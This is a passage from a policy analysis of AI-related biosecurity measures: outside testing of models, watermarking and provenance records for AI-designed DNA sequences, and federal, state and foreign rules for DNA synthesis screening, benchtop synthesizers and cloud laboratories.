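In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised both outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signatories set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A trigger would have to replace "where appropriate"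 with a description of the cases that require testing.

### Delay and the length of the window

Developers mostly object to the time that testing takes. An early draft of the June executive order would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Some people in the industry wanted 14, and President Trump settled on 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

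A fixed testing window would delay each release by at most 45 days, and the delays would not add up, because a company can work on its next model while testers examine the current one. If the rule covered every developer, it would not put any of them behind a rival in the same market. A delay would do more harm when a new model fixes a safety problem in the old one, so a law would need an exemption for urgent repairs. The five senators worried more about unpredictability. They argued that customers who fear sudden shutdowns may turn to Chinese models, and noted that shares in one Chinese AI company roughly doubled after the June suspension. A window with known dates would be easier to plan around than a sudden shutdown.

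Even 45 days is too short for a laboratory trial, which provides the best kind of evidence. The novices studied by Hong and colleagues spent 56 days in the laboratory, and a trial large enough to detect a doubling of their success would have needed about 640 people. Within the window, testers could run written tests, automated tasks and a few short practical exercises. To work around this limit, they could keep running laboratory trials on models already in use and spend the window measuring how much the new model differs from them. If the difference exceeded an agreed amount, the new model could be released first to a limited group of customers while a new trial ran.

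### Secrets and the shortage of testers

Testing gives outsiders sensitive information about a company's technology and about dangerous biology. Patrick Hedger of the industry group NetChoice said in a statement quoted by ArcaMax that the bill to put CAISSI into law had an "aggressive auditing regime" that could put trade secrets at risk. The June executive order already provides for confidentiality, cybersecurity and protection against insiders, and a law on biological testing could do the same. Testers should keep dangerous questions and answers secret, but they could still publish which abilities they tested, who did the work, and whether the model passed an agreed threshold. There is much less reason to hide the rules for testing, since they contain no dangerous biology.

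The shortage of qualified people is harder to deal with. A biological tester has to understand laboratory work, language models and security, and many of the people who do already work for developers or advise them. The EU code allows for this shortage by excusing companies that can't find an evaluator, but that exception weakens the duty most where testing is hardest. Money would help, though slowly. With its British counterpart's budget, CAISI would have about $80 million a year, which is small compared with what developers spend on training models. A law could charge developers a fee to fund the testing and let the government choose the testers.

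### Changes after release

Testers may also miss what happens once millions of people have a model. Users find new ways of working with it, connect it to other software and learn from each other. The company also changes the model, as Anthropic did in August when it loosened the biology blocks on Fable 5. Results from a test of the original safeguards would then have been out of date.

This is a reason to repeat tests, and a law could require a new outside test before a developer substantially loosens a biological safeguard. This trigger would be easier to define than most of the signs discussed so far, because the developer knows exactly when it happens. Prompt incident reports like those in Warner's bill would help with the problems that only users discover.

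Openly downloadable models are the hardest case because once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't get it back or restore safeguards that they have removed. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crash-tests cars and publishes the results. But American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the agency usually tests cars already on sale. That works partly because the agency can order a recall.

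Testing before release therefore matters more for an open model than for one that stays on a company's computers, and it has to cover what the model could do after someone modifies it. Warner's July bill (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) would include any model that "could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to national security or public health. This is a sensible way to cover open models, although someone has to test a model to know whether it meets the definition.

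American law would do little about open models that foreign developers publish untested. Congress could restrict American companies that host them, but people could still download copies elsewhere. CAISSI or a private evaluator could test such a model as soon as it appeared and warn DNA synthesis providers and laboratories about what it can do. By then, those providers and laboratories would be among the few still able to act on the result.

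## Marking and tracing sequences designed by AI

Panjabi's order trigger would fire when someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern from a DNA synthesis provider or runs one through an automated laboratory. An order happens at one company on one day, so it should be easier to observe than a gradual fall in the skill that dangerous work requires. But a provider normally can't tell whether AI generated a sequence, which is why Panjabi pairs this trigger with watermarking and tracing tools.

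### What a provider can tell from an order

A provider receives a string of letters and some details about the customer. *Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking* (Provatas, Galanopoulos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) points out that DNA doesn't record whether it came from an organism, a human designer or a model. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* (Brackmann, Reiners and colleagues, 2026) says that designed proteins tend to have sequences that don't occur in nature. An unfamiliar sequence is therefore a hint of AI design, but it could also come from an uncatalogued organism or from a scientist who designed it without AI.

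Panjabi doesn't say how much AI involvement makes a sequence count as designed by AI. One customer might copy a published sequence from a chatbot's answer, while another might use a biological design tool to create a new sequence and then edit it by hand. A workable trigger would probably leave out the chatbot case, since the customer could have found the same sequence in a public database.

The other condition is also unsettled. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal article from April 2026, applies the term "sequence of concern" to anything that people could misuse to cause significant harm, whether or not it appears on an official list. Palya and Nelson (2026), in *ADAPT*, write that the field has no definition that screeners can use in practice. Two providers could therefore disagree about whether the same order met the trigger.

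Legitimate research would also set off the trigger as Panjabi words it, and probably already has, because vaccine developers order parts of dangerous viruses and some of them use AI design tools. The trigger should apply only if the provider has checked the customer and found no good reason for the order.

With that condition added, AI's role hardly affects what the provider should do. The provider should refuse a dangerous order from a customer with no good reason for it, whether or not AI designed the sequence. AI's role matters for policy, because such an order for an AI-designed sequence would be evidence that design tools had begun to contribute to misuse. The trigger should include AI's role only if some further action depends on it, such as new safeguards on the tool that the customer used.

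### How a watermark works

A watermark in a biological sequence is a pattern that people can't see but a computer with the right key can detect. *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, compares it to the marks that authenticate banknotes.

A design tool often has several acceptable choices for the next piece of a sequence. In one common watermarking method, the tool uses a secret key to label each choice heads or tails, in effect at random, and picks heads slightly more often. Someone with the key can later count the heads. In a sequence with 1,000 labels and no watermark, about 500 should be heads, and the chance of 560 or more is about 1 in 12,000.

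The checker also has to find the marked part, which may sit anywhere in a longer order. Provatas and colleagues had theirs search 16,136 overlapping stretches of each sequence. With that many attempts, a result that chance produces once in 12,000 tries is no longer surprising. They wanted at most a 1% chance of a false alarm for the whole sequence, so they required a result at least this unlikely in a single stretch:

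0.01 / 16,136 ≈ 0.0000006

or about 1 in 1.6 million. Even at that standard, the checker found all 3,088 marked sequences from each of two small models that write DNA. It wrongly reported a mark in only one or two of every thousand ordinary sequences.

The marked and unmarked sequences did not differ detectably on 14 statistical measures, but the researchers did not make the DNA to see whether it still worked. Google DeepMind has tested its own method, SynthID Bio, in the laboratory. Kohli, Stutz and colleagues (2026) announced the method on 30 September in *SynthID Bio*. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Bio can watermark AI-designed protein binders without breaking them* that DeepMind tested proteins designed to attach to one of three targets. For each target, the marked designs worked as often as unmarked ones and attached as strongly. DeepMind and its academic partners have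 also marked the genome of a virus that infects bacteria, and in early tests the marked viruses still functioned.

NTI calls SynthID Bio a proof of concept. DeepMind has made versions of ProteinMPNN, a common tool for designing protein sequences, and AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, that mark their output. It is releasing the code and models to researchers. No widely used design tool is publicly known to mark its output by default yet. The AlphaFold 3 mark is also of little use for Panjabi's trigger because it is in the predicted three-dimensional structure, and a DNA provider receives only a sequence.

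Other groups are working on the same problem. For example, *MARCO (2026)* proposes a way to add marks to existing protein-generating models without retraining them.

### Records of origin

A record of origin can give a provider much more information than a watermark can. NTI's *Improving Biosecurity through Metadata Capture* proposes that design software send a file with each order, listing where the design came from, how people edited it, and which tools and users were involved. The fuller version, NTI's *A Proposal for Biodesign Metadata Exchange for Use in Biosecurity*, adds the intended use. At present, a provider that receives an unfamiliar order must either question the customer, which takes time and money, or fill the order without knowing what it is for.

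Customers could alter such a file before sending it. Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, propose records that would reveal any alteration. Each entry would carry a short code calculated from the entry itself and from the code before it:

codeₙ = H(codeₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

where H is a function whose result changes completely if anyone changes its input. Altering an old entry would change every later code. A cryptographic signature from the computer itself would show where the record was made. This protects a true record from later tampering, but it can't show that a customer who typed "vaccine research" at the start was being honest.

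| | What a provider could learn before filling an order | What an investigator could learn after an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Whether a particular tool probably produced the sequence | Which tool produced it, and perhaps which user, if the mark includes an identity code |
| Record of origin | The tools, users, edits and stated purpose | The history of the design, if the record still exists |
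| Provider's own order records | Whether the customer has ordered before | Who ordered a matching sequence |

Providers already keep records of the sequences they make, and Brackmann and colleagues consider these records critical for investigating an incident that involves a designed protein. In many cases, therefore, the only new information investigators would get from a watermark is the name of the design tool. A watermark would help more if someone had made the DNA on a benchtop machine, since no provider would have a record of the sequence.

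Privacy is another reason to want watermarks. Scientists have proposed logging every synthesized sequence with a central authority, but companies want to keep unreleased drug designs secret. *Enhancing privacy in biosecurity with watermarked protein design*, a 2025 paper, offers watermarking as an alternative that would still let an authority trace a harmful protein.

### What the Bipartisan Commission recommended

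The recommendation Panjabi cites comes from the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026). The Commission published this short document in July, after a public meeting on AI and biological threats on 4 June, to add AI to the 15 technologies it already considered priorities for biodefense. The update lists six areas that need investment. One of them is technology for marking what biological design tools produce, or otherwise recording its origin, so that a sequence made by AI can be recognised and followed back to its source.

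The Commission names no agency to do this and sets no budget or deadline. It calls on the United States to invest alongside industry and international partners. It does not ask for a law requiring developers to mark anything, and as a private body it could not have imposed one. The White House accord of 29 September doesn't create such a requirement either, because it doesn't cover the makers of biological design tools.

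Panjabi credits the Commission only with the watermarking measure, but all three of his actions match items it had recommended in July. The Commission's list also includes red-teaming AI models before deployment, and better screening at DNA synthesis providers, cloud laboratories and benchtop machines. The Commission wanted these measures as permanent investments that didn't depend on a warning sign. Panjabi added a trigger to each, although his order trigger can hardly be met until the tracing tools are in use.

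The Commission also calls for software that can distinguish natural sequences from AI-generated ones. This might suit Panjabi's trigger better, because it would not depend on the cooperation of whoever made the design tool. But the software would have to infer AI's involvement from the sequence alone, so it would probably make more mistakes than a check for a deliberate mark.

### A mark as reassurance or as a warning

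People who support watermarking disagree about what a provider should conclude from a mark. Roy Sleator, a biologist at Munster Technological University, said in Live Science's *Scientists can now 'watermark' AI-generated proteins to deter bioweapon creation* that a mark could flag engineered proteins for extra biosecurity checks. NTI instead sees the mark as a sign that a sequence is probably safe, provided that only tools with good safeguards add it. DeepMind also intends the mark to show that an order came from a trusted model.

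An invented example shows how much these uses differ. Suppose providers receive a million unfamiliar orders, 100 of them dangerous. Suppose also that half of the harmless orders carry a mark, but only 5% of the dangerous ones do, because tools that add the mark also refuse most dangerous requests.

| | Marked | Unmarked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Harmless | 499,950 | 499,950 | 999,900 |

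About 1 in 100,000 marked orders is dangerous, compared with 1 in 5,300 unmarked ones, so a provider could reasonably clear marked orders faster and spend the time saved on the rest. But only 5 of the 100 dangerous orders would carry the mark, so Panjabi's trigger would miss any of the other 95 that AI had designed. If even fewer dangerous orders carried the mark, it would be stronger evidence that an order is safe, but the trigger would catch fewer dangerous AI designs.

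Treating the mark as a warning would also discourage its use. Nearly all marked orders are harmless, and scientists whose orders were delayed because of a mark would have good reason to choose an unmarked tool. Providers can avoid this by checking for danger first. If an order seems dangerous and the customer has no good explanation, the provider can then look for a mark or ask for a record of origin to find out whether AI was involved. This approach would suit Panjabi's trigger, though it would still miss designs from unmarked tools.

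Treating a mark as reassurance also partly answers the worry that marks won't survive editing. Scientists often alter a design before ordering it, and Brackmann and colleagues warn that this could make a mark harder to trace. Random changes may be less of a problem than they feared, since Provatas and colleagues still found every marked sequence after a single random change, and nearly every one after dozens. They did not test deliberate tampering, which DeepMind says is still a challenge to resist. But a customer gains nothing by removing a mark that serves as reassurance, because the order then gets the same scrutiny as any other unmarked one. If marks instead serve as evidence for a trigger, a missing mark doesn't show that a sequence wasn't designed by AI.

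### Who would make developers use marks

Much of the governance of AI models relies on there being a few large companies to deal with, but universities and small groups make many of the biological design tools. Most protein design tools are openly available, and many don't require users to identify themselves. The laws in California and New York and the European rules for advanced AI target general-purpose models, so they largely don't cover small models trained only on biological data. Twist Bioscience's *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, a set of recommendations from experts who met in January 2025, builds on earlier voluntary commitments by protein designers. Harvard's Belfer Center describes American governance in this area as fragmented and slow.

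Nobody can add a mark to copies of a tool that people have already downloaded. Newer tools could carry one, and many scientists would switch to them because they work better. Research funders could speed up the switch by requiring marks in the tools they pay for, and providers could help by filling marked orders faster. Neither step would affect someone determined to use an old or unmarked tool. The Commission accepts that people can run open-source models without any company's oversight, and that no single measure will close the gaps.

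Someone also has to look after the keys. A key would be hard to keep secret if every provider had a copy, but a central checking service would see customers' unreleased designs. Berke and colleagues found similar problems with audit trails. They write that the technical parts already exist, and that the larger obstacles are that no institution is ready to run the shared system, the work would fall unevenly on researchers, and few organisations have the staff to review the records. They recommend that policymakers settle the governance before investing further in the technology. The Commission's list is mainly about investment, but RAND's advice seems the better guide to what is missing now that DeepMind is giving away a working method.

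### Origin and function

Even a perfect mark would not show what a sequence does, which is what a provider most needs to know. Natural sequences can be deadly, and most AI-generated ones are harmless. Provatas and colleagues state that detecting their mark is "not a certificate of biological origin or safe use".

Current screening doesn't measure function either. It mostly compares an order with known sequences of concern, which authorities define largely by the organism they come from. *Beyond sequence similarity*, published in May 2026, explains that this method flags harmless sequences from regulated organisms and can miss hazardous ones that don't resemble anything on the list. Palya and Nelson propose a research programme to build tools that assess sequences by function, which current tools can't do. Brackmann and colleagues suggest comparing predicted protein structures as a partial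 substitute, but warn that this takes a lot of computing and could slow screening.

A test of a dangerous sequence's function can't show whether AI designed it, and a government needs to know that to judge whether AI is changing the threat. But if there were money for only one, testing function would protect people sooner than tracing origin, because a provider could use the result to refuse a dangerous order at once.

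## Screening DNA orders, benchtop machines and automated laboratories

Along with his experience trigger, Panjabi calls for wider screening by DNA synthesis providers, cloud laboratories and makers of benchtop synthesizers. If AI ever replaced much of the practice that dangerous work requires, these businesses could still refuse to supply the DNA, the equipment or the laboratory time. DNA providers have checked orders for nearly two decades. Federal rules for makers of benchtop machines became much stricter in November 2026, but cloud laboratories have no comparable rules.

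### How a provider checks an order

A provider checks the sequence and the customer. Software compares the order with known sequences of concern. If it finds a match, a specialist usually reviews it, because many matches are harmless. Staff also confirm the customer's identity and may ask about the institution and the purpose of the work. The provider can then fill the order, refuse it or report it to the authorities. The US health department guidance outlined in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* also recommends that anyone who passes on a sequence of concern check the recipient and keep a record.

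The gene synthesis industry began screening orders on its own. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to a 2002 experiment that showed gene synthesis could be misused. In the mid-2000s, private organisations wrote screening software for voluntary use. In 2009, several companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members now hold most of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity and follow a common screening protocol.

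DNA screening is therefore voluntary for much of the market, and competition weakens it as it weakens AI companies' promises. Anemone Franz of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues in *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that companies with good screening bear costs that less careful rivals avoid. This is why many providers would like a law requiring screening.

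### Why benchtop machines and cloud laboratories are different

A DNA synthesis provider sees every sequence it makes, but the maker of a benchtop synthesizer sells a machine whose owner then decides what to make. Checking the buyer at the time of sale is useful, but it can't show what the machine will produce years later or who will be using it.

The alternative is to have the machine check each job. This requires either a connection to an outside screening service or a regularly updated copy of the screening software. Both are awkward for a company that bought the machine to keep its designs private. A rule about new purchases also doesn't cover machines that laboratories already own.

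Sentinel Bio is a non-profit organisation that runs a programme on DNA security. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, its staff members Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) consider secure benchtop machines necessary to their goals for 2030, but could not find anyone working on them full-time.

A cloud laboratory's customer sends instructions for an experiment, and DNA may be only one part of that experiment. To judge the request, the laboratory has to understand what the steps would achieve together. Government policies describe some worrying types of experiment, but software can't match instructions against a description as easily as it matches a sequence against a list. However, a cloud laboratory has more information than a DNA provider does. It has an account for each customer and a log of what its machines did, so it could adopt customer checks and record-keeping fairly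 quickly, even before anyone works out how to screen experiments.

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) explains that the United States has no single biosecurity law with enforceable penalties beyond the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers only certain dangerous agents and toxins. A cloud laboratory that handles none of these and takes no federal money mostly follows its own policies. Sentinel Bio is starting a programme on automated laboratories and contract research companies.

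A July 2026 federal policy on high-risk research draws a line similar to Panjabi's. It applies when researchers plan to make or modify an agent that meets its definition of dangerous, including one they first designed on a computer. It does not cover purely computational work unless that work involves a country or other entity of concern.

### Federal policy from 2024 to late 2026

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued a screening framework on 29 April 2024. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, recipients of federal life-science funding could, as a condition of that funding, buy synthetic nucleic acids (DNA and its chemical relative RNA) and benchtop machines for making them only from providers that followed the framework. Providers vouched for their own compliance.

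On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework and add ways to enforce it. The order also called for a strategy to extend screening to research that isn't federally funded. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, also called for enforcement instead of self-attestation, and a way for providers to share information about suspicious customers.

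No new framework appeared within the 90 days. Legis1 (2026) reported that in July 2026 Congress's research service still could not determine whether OSTP had finished the work. The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline and four weeks after Panjabi's article.

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy much stricter than the one it replaces. Federally funded researchers must buy from certified suppliers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and red-team both suppliers and screening software. Suppliers must verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines must not run any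 job that an approved screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

The policy doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that sells to both federally and privately funded customers may decide to screen everyone, but one with only private customers doesn't have to change anything. The Congressional Research Service notes that the duties fall on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on developers of AI models or biological design tools. A later administration could rewrite the policy, and NIST can carry out its part only if it has the money.

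The time it takes to widen screening poses a difficulty for Panjabi's third trigger. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, 29 months after the order that called for it. If officials had waited for proof that AI had reduced the need for experience before starting to widen screening, beginners could have had more than two years of AI help before the new checks were complete.

### California's law

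California went further than the federal government in one respect when its governor signed a gene synthesis bill on 30 September 2026, the day after the White House accord. The law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026), applies to DNA providers and makers of benchtop machines that produce or sell in the state, regardless of who funds the customer. These companies must follow the 2024 federal framework and post a public statement that they do. The law requires companies to do everything they "should" do under the framework. The state attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for each day of a violation.

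The legislators tied the law to only the September 2024 version of the framework, so that no federal revision could change state law without their consent. Five weeks later the White House replaced that framework. A provider with federally funded customers in California will therefore have to satisfy both the old framework and the new policy until the legislature amends the law. California relies on the company's own statement of compliance, while the new federal policy adds outside testing.

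| Measure | Whom it binds | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House policy of November 2026 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Phased in, with full effect in October 2027 |
| California's AB 1864 | Providers and benchtop makers producing or selling in California | Signed in September 2026, with some duties delayed until October 2027 |
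| S. 3741 | Providers and benchtop makers selling to anyone in the United States | Introduced in January 2026 and not passed |
| UK screening guidance of October 2024 | No one, because it is voluntary | Published |
| EU Biotech Act | Sellers of synthetic DNA and benchtop machines in the EU | Proposed by the European Commission in December 2025 |

### What S. 3741 would require

The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) would cover the rest of the American market. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced it on 29 January 2026. It would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules and require it to review them at least every two years.

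Under those rules, every covered provider would have to screen orders against an official list and verify each customer's identity and legitimacy. Providers would also report suspicious orders to a shared system that protects customers' privacy. Anyone receiving federal funds could buy only from providers that complied.

The Secretary of Commerce would decide which sequences belong on the list, after consulting other agencies, companies and scientists. The public could propose additions, and the department could add a sequence provisionally through an expedited procedure. NIST would develop ways to judge whether an unfamiliar sequence is dangerous, including prototype software that predicts what a sequence does.

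Auditors would check that providers had examined orders and customers properly, and testers would red-team the providers at random intervals. A provider that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem before it lost its certified status. The attorney general could ask a court to stop a violation or to award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual and $750,000 against a company. California's highest daily penalty would add up to $750,000 after 150 days. The sponsors still need to correct the enforcement section, which cites a nonexistent paragraph on the grace period.

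The bill explicitly covers benchtop machines, including those sold by resellers, but leaves the department to decide what screening the machines must do. It doesn't mention cloud laboratories. A cloud laboratory that makes DNA and sells it to customers would count as a provider, but one that only runs experiments with DNA from elsewhere apparently would not. Panjabi is asking for more than the bill would require, because he names cloud laboratories.

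The bill has smaller gaps too. The definition covers companies selling "to persons in the United States", so an American provider could sell abroad without screening under this law. It doesn't clearly cover companies that resell DNA made by others. The bill also doesn't explicitly require record-keeping for orders, although the Commerce Department could perhaps add that requirement.

AI doesn't appear in the text at all, so a provider would have the same duties whether or not AI designed the sequence.

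A separate part of the bill would require OSTP to assess all federal oversight of biosecurity and biosafety within 90 days and draw up a plan to improve it. OSTP would have to list each agency's powers, find overlaps and gaps, and consider whether the government needs a new body. It would report to Congress within another 90 days and begin whatever changes current law allows.

In *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, written for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) see this review as the start of a more basic reform. They complain that governments have added rules after each crisis without evaluating them. Some of those rules would not have prevented the incidents that led to them. They call the 90-day deadline ambitious, and OSTP's record with its last 90-day deadline supports that. But the review is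 also the most likely place for someone to notice the gap in existing rules on cloud laboratories.

### Whether the bill has moved

Panjabi correctly writes that the bill had not advanced. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. In April, AIP's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a page in a bill tracker, still listed the introduction as its only action. On 12 November NTI urged Congress to combine it with a House bill and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. S. 3741, like Warner's bill, will lapse when the current Congress ends.

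The bill stalled despite having supporters. The Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026) lists endorsements from DNA companies including Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. In June, the signatories of an open letter asked Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) from FAI, a think tank that helped organise the letter. It is easier for AI executives to support binding rules for another industry than for their own, but leaders of the DNA companies also signed.

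Other bills have made more progress. The House passed H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, in July 2026, and the Senate received it on 21 July, according to BillTrack50. The bill's text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) directs NIST to work on screening tools and standards, and to develop guidelines for the risks of engineering biology, including those from AI. The standards would be voluntary, so the House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* describes the approach as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation". They would still be useful if a later law required screening, because inspectors would need standards to test against.

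H.R. 10197, the bipartisan House bill that NTI wants to combine with S. 3741, covers the security of DNA synthesis in domestic and foreign trade. Its sponsors introduced it on 31 August, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026) shows that it was referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Two older proposals, the Securing Gene Synthesis Act and the Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act, would also have required screening. The Senate included the second in a 2023 pandemic preparedness package, so this is at least the third year that Congress has had such a bill without passing it.

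### Britain and the European Union

The British government published screening guidance for providers and users of synthetic DNA in October 2024. The government asks providers to check sequences and customers, much as in American guidance, but the British guidance creates no legal duty and carries no penalty. It applies to both privately and publicly funded work, whereas the American policy binds only people who take federal money.

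The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would require companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in the EU to screen for sequences of concern and check their customers. Like S. 3741 and unlike the White House policy, it would apply regardless of who pays for the research. The European Parliament and the member states' governments both have to agree to it. Until a law takes effect, the main safeguards in Europe are voluntary screening by providers and export controls on some genetic material from dangerous organisms leaving the EU.

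Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, considers these efforts alongside American policy and another effort in New Zealand. She suggests that US rules on market access could spread screening abroad faster than diplomacy, because foreign companies would adopt it to keep their American customers. A similar European law would strengthen the effect if one screening system could satisfy both sets of rules.

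### What screening costs

An invented example gives a sense of the cost. Suppose that a provider receives 100,000 orders a year, that its software flags 1% of them, and that a specialist paid $60 an hour spends an hour on each:

100,000 × 0.01 × $60 = $60,000

or 60 cents an order. A large company could absorb this easily. A small one also has to buy or adapt the software and hire someone who understands the results, and would spread those costs over far fewer orders. Free software helps. Tessa Alexanian, who now leads Sentinel Bio's DNA programme, previously built an open-source screening tool. A rule for the whole market would also mean that careful companies no longer lost business to careless ones.

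The delays matter more than the money. Researchers who study dangerous viruses, including vaccine developers, will have their orders flagged repeatedly, while yeast researchers may never notice the system. S. 3741 tries to limit the delays with faster reviews for universities and other institutions with a good record, and it exempts clearly harmless products from customer checks. The government would also help providers with ambiguous results.

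A university address is not enough to show that an order is safe, since the researcher in Anthropic's avian influenza case worked at a credible institution. Faster review for reputable institutions should therefore skip repeated identity checks but still include questions about any unusual sequence.

### Customers' privacy

When only the provider screens an order, screening adds little to the risk that the customer's unreleased designs will leak. The risk grows when information leaves the provider. That would happen under S. 3741's shared system, and it happens under the White House policy, in which approved screeners report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI.

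The bill requires the shared system to protect privacy and exempts customer information from public records requests. These protections would stop competitors from requesting the data, but they wouldn't help if the database were badly secured. Since most flagged orders come from legitimate scientists, direct reporting could also fill government files with harmless research. Reporting only the cases that a provider has failed to resolve would reduce this, but it would mean trusting the provider's judgment. NTI counts direct reporting as a strength of the new policy, and it has the clear benefit of preventing a provider from quietly ignoring a flag to keep a customer.

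### Foreign providers

American rules can't stop someone abroad from buying DNA from a foreign company that doesn't screen orders, but they can set conditions for selling to Americans. Franz points out that these would apply to Chinese companies too. She puts the US share of the world DNA synthesis market at 55%, which makes access to that market valuable.

In 2025 the House committee on China wrote to the heads of the FBI and national intelligence about the work of GenScript Biotechnology, a large DNA supplier, with American companies, citing the company's ties to China, according to the Idaho Business Review's *US lawmakers introduce bill to screen sales of potentially dangerous synthetic DNA* (2026). Good screening there would address customers' misuse of DNA but not the worry about what the company learns from their orders, so Congress needs a separate rule for that.

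Enforcement is also harder abroad. A court can award damages against a foreign company with no American office or property, but the plaintiff may never collect them. Barring federally funded laboratories from buying from such companies would probably be more effective, because the government can punish the laboratories.

Monrad and colleagues want more than 80% of the companies that provide DNA or benchtop machines to screen by 2030, and 90% of providers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. If dangerous orders went to companies at random, and the 90% applied to those that screen, the combined figure would be

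0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

so screening would catch about 72% of them. The real figure could be higher or lower, because the companies differ greatly in size and customers don't choose among them at random. The target is still a useful reminder that no one expects screening to be complete, even in a few years' time.

### The limits of a list

Franz reports that researchers led by Microsoft found AI-designed sequences that some screening software missed, and that developers then closed most of the gap. NTI wants Congress to authorise NIST to test screeners regularly against AI-designed sequences, so that fixes don't depend on outside researchers happening to find the flaws.

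Supporters of screening acknowledge that it may not be enough. Monrad and colleagues, who have long championed it, write that screening could become "less robust than we previously hoped", and that they would then give it lower priority. They also want better ways to report signs of misuse to the police, which would help when a refusal alone doesn't end the danger.

Whoever maintains a list also has to update it quickly. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) urged Congress to put screening into law so that it survives a change of administration, and to create a way to update it without new legislation. S. 3741 would do both. Its expedited procedure would suit Panjabi's method better than "wider screening" does, because officials could agree in advance that a particular kind of evidence puts a sequence on the list provisionally.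 Providers would already be screening orders, so they could act on the change as soon as their software had the new list.

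## Who would declare a trigger met, and the case for acting without one

Officials could disagree about whether one of Panjabi's three triggers had been met, so someone has to decide that and order the response. When Panjabi sets out the triggers, he pairs each with a response but doesn't say who would make the decision or give the order.

### Who would decide

In the Cambodian case, everyone involved in the decision worked in the same White House. Panjabi's team judged the evidence, and the national security adviser decided whether to take it to the President, who could start the purchase of vaccines. But with AI and biology, the people most likely to see a warning sign first usually have little power to respond to it.

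| Event | Who would probably see it first | Who could respond in the United States today |
|---|---|---|
| A non-expert uses AI to get past problems that needed expert judgment | Outside testers, academic researchers or the model's developer | No one can require outside testing for biological risk, though the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to restrict two models in June 2026 |
| Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern or runs one through an automated laboratory | The DNA provider or the laboratory | The business can refuse the job and the FBI can investigate, but no one can make toolmakers mark their output |
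| AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Researchers who run trials with beginners | The White House can tighten screening for federally funded buyers, and Congress or a state can do so for others |

No single federal agency has ever been responsible for biosecurity, according to *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026), a Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. This gap predates the debate about AI. Evans and colleagues write that the United States "still lacks clear, accountable oversight for biological risks".

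Under the International Health Regulations, a single laboratory result can oblige a government to notify WHO, with almost no need for judgment. Specialists would have to decide whether AI has replaced expert judgment, and the best informed of them have reasons to prefer one answer. A developer can read its users' conversations, but it might lose sales if it declared the trigger met. Government testers answer to an administration that also promotes the AI industry. University scientists are more independent, but they have no authority to make anyone act.

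The closest American precedent is the June 2026 executive order on models with advanced hacking abilities. It has the National Security Agency (NSA) judge which models have those abilities, but developers can refuse to cooperate (Breaking Defense, 2026). A biological version would need an agency with as much expertise in biology as the NSA has in hacking, and an official with the authority to require a response.

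In international health emergencies, a committee of experts advises WHO's director-general, who decides. An AI trigger could work similarly. A scientific panel would have a fixed number of days to decide whether the event had occurred. If it had, a named official would have to order the agreed measure or publish the reasons for refusing. Without the duty to give reasons, the official could quietly do nothing, and the trigger would again be only a threshold, which doesn't require action.

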